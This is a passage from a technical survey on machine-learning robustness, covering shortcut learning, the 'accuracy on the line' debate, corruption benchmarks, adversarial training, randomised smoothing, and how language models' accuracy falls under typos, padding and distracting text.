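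*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 designs of vision transformer, a common type of image model, on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets. The gap between the best and worst of a thousand designs averaged 1.39 points in test accuracy and 3.8 points in accuracy under shift, where the widest gap was 11.85 points. Two designs picked at random would usually differ by less. However, the team took all the designs from three large shared networks instead of training each separately, which may have made them more alike than independently trained models.

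### Shortcuts

In an underspecified problem, the test score can't separate good solutions from bad ones. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in some conditions that matter, and a model that relies on one scores higher on the test than a better model that ignores it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Using the marks raised test accuracy because they carried information from a doctor's examination, but a model meant to help with the diagnosis will mostly see moles that nobody has marked yet.

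X-ray models have failed in similar ways. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites 2018 work by Zech and colleagues in which chest X-ray classifiers relied on physical features of the scanner that did not carry over to new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had also learned shortcuts.

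*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a shift in the data can reverse the ranking of two models. In the simulation, an object's shape gives the right answer about 85% of the time, while its colour agrees with the answer in 98% of the training cases but only 2% of the cases after the shift. Ordinary training produced a model with nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% after the shift. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Anyone choosing by accuracy before the shift would have picked the first model, which was then about 14 points more accurate.

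A complete reversal of colour is extreme. If only a share $q$ of cases in use comes from the reversed distribution, the ordinary model's accuracy is about $99-85q$ percent, and it remains the better choice until $q$ reaches about 16%. So whether relying on colour is a mistake depends on where the model will be used.

The effect also appears with photographs. In an object detection experiment, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) varied the share of trucks in the data that were white. When that share rose from 75% to 90%, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the truck score on test images without the colour bias fell by 21%.

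Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that ordinary training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut even when the real evidence is sufficient by itself. Their standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels, trained on photos in which most cows stand on grass and most camels stand on sand.

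An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the shape is a cow's and $-1$ if it is a camel's, and let $g$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The model answers "cow" if $a s+b g$ is positive. Training starts with both weights, $a$ and $b$, at zero. The background matches the animal in 90% of the training photos and conflicts with it in 10%, so the first adjustment adds 0.8 to $b$ for every 1 it adds to $a$. With the cross-entropy loss, $b$ eventually settles near $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx 1.1$, while $a$ keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

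A cow in full view on sand then gets a total of $a-1.1$, which is positive once $a$ exceeds 1.1. But if bushes hide most of the cow, so that its shape counts only a quarter as much, the total is $a/4-1.1$, and the model answers "camel" until $a$ exceeds 4.4. The model still classifies the same mostly hidden cow correctly on grass, and since most cows in the test set also stand on grass, the problem barely lowers the test score.

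Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that a fully trained model classifies typical examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one at a time, so disturbing the inputs flips its answers on the exceptions far more often. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of water and land birds shown mostly against matching backgrounds. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on its worst group was only 57.3%. Kumar then used the flipped answers to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data, which raised that accuracy to 80.8%.

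Shortcuts also occur in systems built around language models. Developers use reward models to score other models' answers during training. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models meant to judge text and images together had learned shortcuts that relied on the text alone. These shortcuts worked on data like the training data but failed elsewhere. A training method designed to counter them raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% in six tests on data that differed from the training data.

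### The objection from accuracy on the line

Even if all this is true, it could make little difference in practice. If accuracy under a shift rises with test accuracy, the model that is most accurate on the test set is usually also the most accurate after the shift. Treating robustness as a separate attribute would then be redundant, and developers could just keep raising test accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on data from their training distribution were often more accurate on shifted data too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to deep networks, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other.

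On most of the shifts they studied, the points fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Without this rescaling, the trend has to bend as accuracies approach 100%. It also spaces accuracies more sensibly, since going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

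The lines fit the results closely. For 219 ImageNet models tested on Recht's new images, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.996). For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, scored on the region where each did worst, $R^2$ was 0.984. Training a model for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the model's size moved it along the line but not off it.

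Miller and colleagues also offered a theory, which shows what the result depends on. Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of spread $\sigma$ around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear model with weights $\theta$ answers according to the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

Now let a shift replace $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length one, and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$. The new accuracy satisfies

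$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term gives the same straight line for every model. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, for example, a model with 84% test accuracy falls to about 76% and one with 97.7% falls to about 92%. The second term measures how closely the model's weights align with the direction of the shift. If that direction is random and $d$ is large, the term is close to zero for almost any model, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The linear relationship therefore holds if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned.

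Attempts to improve on ordinary training had also been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to compare methods designed for shifted data with ordinary training, and found that ordinary training, when done carefully, did as well as the best of them. Nagarajan and colleagues replied that ordinary training still has failures, and that the result may only mean nobody had yet found a substantial improvement.

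*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's internal geometry could predict its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code. Loss on familiar data was a better predictor, and the geometric measures added almost nothing to it. This newer evidence favours the objection, but loss on familiar data could beat these weak alternatives and still not predict well enough to make a separate test unnecessary.

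### Effective robustness

The line also provides a way to measure robustness separately from accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what its test accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is now the function that gives the line's prediction. Suppose the line predicts 62% accuracy under the shift for a model with 76% test accuracy. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 8 points, although it has lost 6 points compared with the standard test. If it scores 62%, its effective robustness is zero and its performance drop is 14 points.

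If every model had an effective robustness of zero, the objection would hold for rankings. Taori and colleagues found something fairly close to this. They tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with some feature intended to make them robust, and most of these features did not help with naturally occurring shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. Three of the best examples gained between about one and two points, and one model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

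High effective robustness, $\rho$, is not enough to recommend a model, because a change in training can raise $\rho$ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model trained with the change and the same model trained without it. On one collection of video frames, models given adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness, measured on networks of the ResNet-50 type, averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results on those frames.

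### What a line leaves open

Even if a model's accuracy on the original test set perfectly predicted its accuracy under the shift, the drop would remain. The best ImageNet model in Recht's experiment still lost more than ten points, and someone deciding whether to use a model at all, rather than which one, needs to know about that drop.

Test accuracy also isn't enough to locate the line. Its slope and position differ from shift to shift, and to find them a researcher has to test several models on labelled examples from the shifted distribution, which amounts to measuring robustness. Some methods are designed to work without labels, for instance by using the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificial image corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

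A tight line is weak evidence about close competitors, too. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the models' test accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points, the line has a slope of one, and individual models deviate from it with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Then

$$R^2=\frac{12^2}{12^2+0.8^2}\approx 0.996.$$

Buyers mostly choose from a shortlist of good models, whose test accuracies might have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. If the deviations from the line stay the same, $R^2$ is then $0.04/(0.04+0.64)$, or about 0.06. This is why Miller's result is compatible with D'Amour's. Test accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly across the whole range from poor models to excellent ones, but it may predict hardly anything among 50 copies that differ only in their seed.

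Broad pretraining can also change the relation. In the theory above, a model that has seen data containing information about the shift is no longer independent of $\Delta$, so it may lie above the line. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on a large collection of images paired with text. Miller and colleagues tested two versions of it on CIFAR-10 without further training, and both were slightly above the line. On photos from wildlife cameras at new sites, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images both groups followed the same line. Most large models now begin with broad pretraining, so a line fitted to models each trained on a single dataset may not apply to them.

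### When the line breaks or reverses

Under some shifts, models' accuracy on the original test data has no close linear relationship with their accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues found this with models that looked for breast cancer in tissue images, when the shifted images came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original test data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The relationship was also weak when they added ordinary pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

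Shortcuts are a more worrying exception. A shift that removes or reverses a shortcut changes the feature that a model relies on, so $\Delta$ is not random relative to $\theta$, and the second term in the formula can be large and negative. If the models with the highest test accuracy also rely most on the shortcut, the line slopes downwards.

Errors in the labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, are enough to break the line or reverse it. The paper also proved a lower bound on a linear model's error on shifted data under such conditions. Roughly, a model that fits a mislabelled example has to use something that distinguishes it from correctly labelled ones, and nuisance features can serve that purpose. This may add little error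 on familiar data but a lot once those features change. The finding matters for chest X-rays, where many training labels come from error-prone software.

The choice of tests may partly explain why researchers so often see accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it examined still showed the pattern. By that reasoning, those datasets don't contain the shifts that would expose harmful shortcuts, so good results on them are little evidence that models don't rely on such shortcuts.

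In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which examples in the shifted test sets each model got right. They then searched for a subset of those examples on which models with higher test accuracy did worse. To guard against chance findings, they chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on the subset using others.

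Models' test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60. The table gives the largest subset found in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
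| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour in tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | Objects in photos | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour in tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera-trap photos | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

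A search for the worst subset will find a bad one even by chance, so the result could be an artifact of the search. In random subsets, however, the trend stayed positive. The share of healthy X-rays was also almost the same in the worst subset as in the full set, 39% against 38%, which rules out the simplest explanation, that better models just call more images abnormal. The results also showed some clinical pattern, since models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

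Wrong labels are harder to rule out, because a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often, which by itself would produce a falling trend. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, not a negative one. But those images are probably a mixture of hard cases and mislabelled ones, so wrong labels could still explain the trend. The experiment does show that a strong average trend can coexist with a reversed one on most of the images.

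Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks. On the same subsets, models with higher test accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on the shifted data, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers don't call this robustness because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

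A line on such a plot can also be an artefact. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, used language models to turn census records into lists of numbers and trained classifiers on these to predict income in different US states. Many of the classifiers gave the same answer for every person. Such a classifier's accuracy is just the share of people in the state for whom that answer is right, so all the classifiers that give the same answer land on the same point of the plot. A dense cluster away from the other points can produce a high $R^2$ even if the working classifiers follow no trend.

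### When accuracy is an adequate stand-in

If two image classifiers are trained on similar data and one has 80% test accuracy and the other 95%, a developer should expect the second to do better in mildly different conditions too. The evidence for this is strong where earlier models' accuracy under the same shift has risen linearly with their test accuracy. In that case, a developer who only needs to rank the two models can skip a separate comparison. The tissue images show why this condition is needed, because a model with 95% test accuracy on them could still do no better than chance on images from another hospital.

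Accuracy is not enough to judge a model when the candidates have nearly the same accuracy, when the training data contain a likely shortcut, or when the user needs to know how many errors to expect. It is also not enough when the average hides poor performance on an important group, or when the model may face attackers, since a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. Many high-stakes uses meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a hospital choosing an X-ray model usually has several similar candidates, labels of doubtful quality, and patients whom an average does not represent.

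Replacing test accuracy with a single robustness score would have the same problem, because models that withstand one shift may not withstand another. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods of countering shortcuts and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark that also varies the backgrounds of objects. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved.

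Measuring accuracy group by group needs enough examples of each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods of correcting shortcuts, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over groups on validation data. These scores consistently overestimated test performance, and in a task about hair colour in portraits they led to a worse model than another setting would have given. Some groups had only two examples in the validation data. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries twenty such models will almost certainly find one with a perfect score for that group.

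## Noise and small changes to the input

Noise is the easiest of the four disturbances to study, because an evaluator can add it to test images that already have labels. The results depend heavily on how the evaluator chooses the noise. A model that stays accurate under random graininess may fail when someone picks the most damaging change of the same size.

### Average case and worst case

Three expected losses separate these situations. For a model $f$ with loss $\ell$, they are

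$$R_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{random}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(f(c(x)),y)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The first is the expected error on undisturbed inputs, defined earlier. In the second, $c$ is a corruption such as blur, drawn at random from a collection $C$. In the third, $\delta$ is a change to a single input, and the radius $\varepsilon$ limits its size. Each input gets the change that most harms the model's prediction. Researchers call an input with such a harmful change an adversarial example.

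Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a linear model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01, adds up the results and answers "pneumonia" if the total is positive. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel moves this score by a typical amount of

$$0.05\times\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01^2}=0.05.$$

The worst change of at most 0.05 per pixel moves it by

$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05=5.$$

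Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so its effects on the model's score nearly cancel, whereas the worst change shifts every pixel so that the effects add up. If an image has a score of 1, the effect of noise would have to be twenty standard deviations from its mean to flip the answer, but a coordinated change of just over 0.01 per pixel is enough. The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with resolution.

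Deep networks, like linear models, can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that this can happen in networks. A network's good score on noisy images therefore doesn't show that it is safe against an attacker.

### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, the best-known test of the average case. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

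Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it counts only the errors that the corruption adds. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose corruption raises one model's error from 24% to 60% and another's from 30% to 62%, while AlexNet's goes from 43.5% to 80%. All these figures are invented except AlexNet's clean error. The first model has the lower corruption error, 75% against 77.5%. But its error rose by 36 points and the second model's by 32, so its relative corruption error is higher, at 99% against 88%.

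Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption error and relative corruption error moved in opposite directions as image classifiers became more accurate. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and average corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but average relative corruption error rose slightly, from 100% to 105%. The newer network made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it made fewer mistakes on all images, and corruption increased its error about as much as before.

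Among models with similar test accuracy, the more accurate one was not always more robust to corruption. DenseNet-121 was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its corruption error was lower, at 73.4%.

The severity levels are a weak point of such benchmarks because "level 3 blur" and "level 3 fog" may not be equally hard. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that dividing by AlexNet's errors only replaces one arbitrary scale with another. Using a different dataset of distorted images that people had also tried to recognise, they rescaled its 65 combinations of distortion and level by how much human accuracy fell. On seven combinations people did about as well as on undistorted images, and on eleven they did not clearly beat guessing. When people can't recognise the object, the image may no longer contain enough information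 to identify it, so a model's mistake on that image is poor evidence of fragility.

### Varying a disturbance continuously

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, replaced programmed corruptions with generated pictures. They started from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images, and trained small add-ons to its parameters, one for every pairing of an object category and a disturbance. With $\theta$ for the original parameters and $\theta_{\text{add}}$ for an add-on, the generator runs with

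$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{add}}.$$

For example, raising $s$ from zero adds more and more snow to a picture that otherwise stays nearly the same. The published benchmark has 192,168 images covering 100 ImageNet categories and 14 disturbances at five levels of severity. Six of the disturbances are weather conditions, and eight are styles such as cartoon or pencil sketch.

An image generator at a high setting may distort an object until it no longer belongs to its category, and a classifier would then be penalized unfairly. Dünkel's team therefore filtered the images automatically, and human checkers found that about 1% of the remaining images still didn't show the intended category.

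Since the same picture exists at many settings, an evaluator can find its failure point, the smallest $s$ at which a classifier misclassifies it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, while many occurred together around $s=1.5$ under the cartoon style. For painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low settings and more at high ones. An average over severities would hide that reversal and could lead a user who expects only mild disturbances to choose the wrong model.

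Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and also reported relative corruption error, again with AlexNet as the baseline. Training mattered at least as much as architecture. A standard vision transformer scored 0.926, while DeiT3, a transformer of similar size with a newer training recipe, scored 0.610. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more accurate than DeiT3 on ordinary images but less robust, scoring 0.686.

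Pretraining without labels helped too. Three versions of the standard transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures scored between 0.636 and 0.732. Pretraining on a larger labelled collection gave 0.722. Bigger models generally did better, though the largest DeiT3 scored slightly below the second largest. The team attributes part of the gain to higher accuracy on ordinary images.

The generated disturbances are more realistic than programmed ones, but still artificial. The generator may change other things when it adds snow, so snow may not be the cause of every failure. A classifier that Dünkel's team trained on a set of real photographs did worse on real bad-weather photos than on the generated ones. The team suspects that the real photos also differed in image quality and size. Either way, the benchmark's accuracy figures aren't reliable predictions of how a model will do on a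 real snowy road.

### Training on altered inputs

The simplest remedy is to add altered copies of the training images and keep their labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 76.7% to 69.3% after training on both ordinary ImageNet pictures and versions repainted in various artistic styles. But gains on one disturbance may not carry over to another. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur was not enough to protect a model against other kinds.

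Worst-case training, usually called adversarial training, chooses the alterations to do as much damage as possible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

For each training image, the program computes which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, makes that change, and trims it if it exceeds the allowed radius. After repeating these steps several times, it updates the model's parameters as in ordinary training, but uses the loss on the altered image.

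In the linear example, with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the worst change moves the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Random noise of 0.05 per pixel typically moves the score by 0.05, both for a model with 10,000 weights of 0.01 and for a model with a single weight of 1. But with a limit of 0.05 per pixel, the worst change moves the first model's score by 5 and the second's by only 0.05. Training on worst-case inputs favours the second kind of model if one informative pixel is enough for the task. If the evidence is spread thinly over many pixels, relying on a few of them may reduce ordinary accuracy. A later section discusses this possible conflict.

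The program can fail to find the worst change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed attack does not rule out a successful one, and that stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences. A broken defence can still help against ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence that attackers had already bypassed on sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, and it cut the rate at which a model's answer changed between frames by 41%.

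### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method comes with a guarantee. Given any classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the answer $f$ gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then no change to the input shorter than

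$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$, where length is ordinary straight-line distance and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform used earlier. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, for example, the certified radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$.

To see why, take the case of two possible answers. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winning answer loses ground fastest if the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, its share after the move is

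$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a move of length 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and the answer keeps its majority until the length reaches 0.64. The argument does not depend on how $f$ works, so it applies to networks far too large for most other methods of proof. The bound is the best possible without further knowledge of $f$. For the linear model above and an image with a score of 1, the bound gives a radius of exactly 1, the length of a change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels.

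Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from many noisy copies of the input. This slows prediction and limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ exceeds about 0.993, which limits the radius to roughly $2.5\sigma$.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The larger radii needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% at the smallest radius to 44% at the largest. These radii are small in practice. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The certificate also doesn't cover rotation or snowfall, which may alter the pixels far more.

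In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Goli and Farnia explain that the radius stays small because strong noise makes the image hard to recognise. They improved the results by dividing the image into groups of pixels, which keeps more of it visible under noise. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers obtained larger radii by combining smoothing with worst-case training, but several papers proved limits on what smoothing can do.

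### Rewording and reformatting

Evaluators of language models edit the prompt, the text a model receives, in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged, because text has no natural counterpart to a small change in brightness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 in which accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent prompt formats, and in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. These are extreme cases from models that are now old.

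*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models more broadly, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. The edits changed words (through typing errors, deleted small words or odd spacing), padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, added text such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, for the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

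| Model | Changed words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

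Padding hardly affected the two commercial models, but changing words lowered every model's score by at least six points. Paraphrasing seems harmless for most models, perhaps because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more standard and easier to process. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 63% of cases. Leaderboard differences of a point or two between such models therefore mean little unless they hold across several formats.

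Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from wording. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, then

$$\text{total variance}=\text{Var}(p_i)+\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i).$$

The second term is the part due to wording, and its share of the total is the brittleness score. The score was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each prompt was run only once, these shares also include any randomness in the models' answers.

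The score can mislead in the same way as a relative measure of corruption. If a model always gets six questions in ten right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their versions, wording accounts for 0.05 of a total variance of 0.21, a score of 24%. A better model that always gets nine right and gets one right in half of its versions scores 53%, although wording affects its answers to only half as many questions.

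Choosing a good prompt can make a model more robust to small changes in the input. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examined 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable when their style changed. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a prompt that nearly always works has little room to vary.

### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words in a prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced characters with neighbours on the keyboard, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent characters. Accuracy was still 84.0% when they added filler such as "um", so longer prompts did not cause the drops.

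One proposed explanation is that a misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens, which are rare in the model's training data and which the model weights too heavily. The mathematics figures probably overstate the problem, however. Character swaps that changed a number turned a right answer wrong in 77% of cases, compared with 33% for other swaps. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and usually its right answer, so no model could be expected to recover. The 33% figure is therefore better evidence of fragility.

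Correcting the prompt before the model answered was unreliable. A spell-checker recovered some accuracy for keyboard errors but lowered it further for swapped letters. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B correct the text, the model's accuracy on one reading test with keyboard errors fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

### Irrelevant text

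Real prompts often contain details irrelevant to the question. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added such details to Bangla school mathematics problems, and adding just two details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, used 11 datasets and three kinds of distraction: a random document, an unrelated chat, and text generated to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with the random document, 62.5 with the unrelated chat and 48.0 with the generated text. The last is a relative fall of 38%, but the overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With an ordinary average of the same results, the relative fall is 29%.

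The damage varied greatly by task. With the lookalike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4.5 points on competition mathematics but 51 on a test that required it to combine facts from several documents. Misleading text is more dangerous where the model has to take its answer from the text it receives. (Long conversations and agents raise further problems, which belong with unfamiliar situations.)

Telling models to ignore distractions helped little, but reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, worked better. Rewarding only the final answer raised Qwen3-4B's score on the lookalike text from 24.6 to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

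### Whether size and reasoning help

Larger models have improved more on formatting changes than on typing errors. In Romanou's results, moving from the 8-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 halved the loss from padding but reduced the loss from changed words only from 9.4 to 7.1 points. Size doesn't guarantee an improvement, since Qwen3 8B did worse with padding than the smaller Qwen3 4B. Zhu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from size on mathematics problems with swapped characters, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 13 points and an 8-billion-parameter one lost 28.

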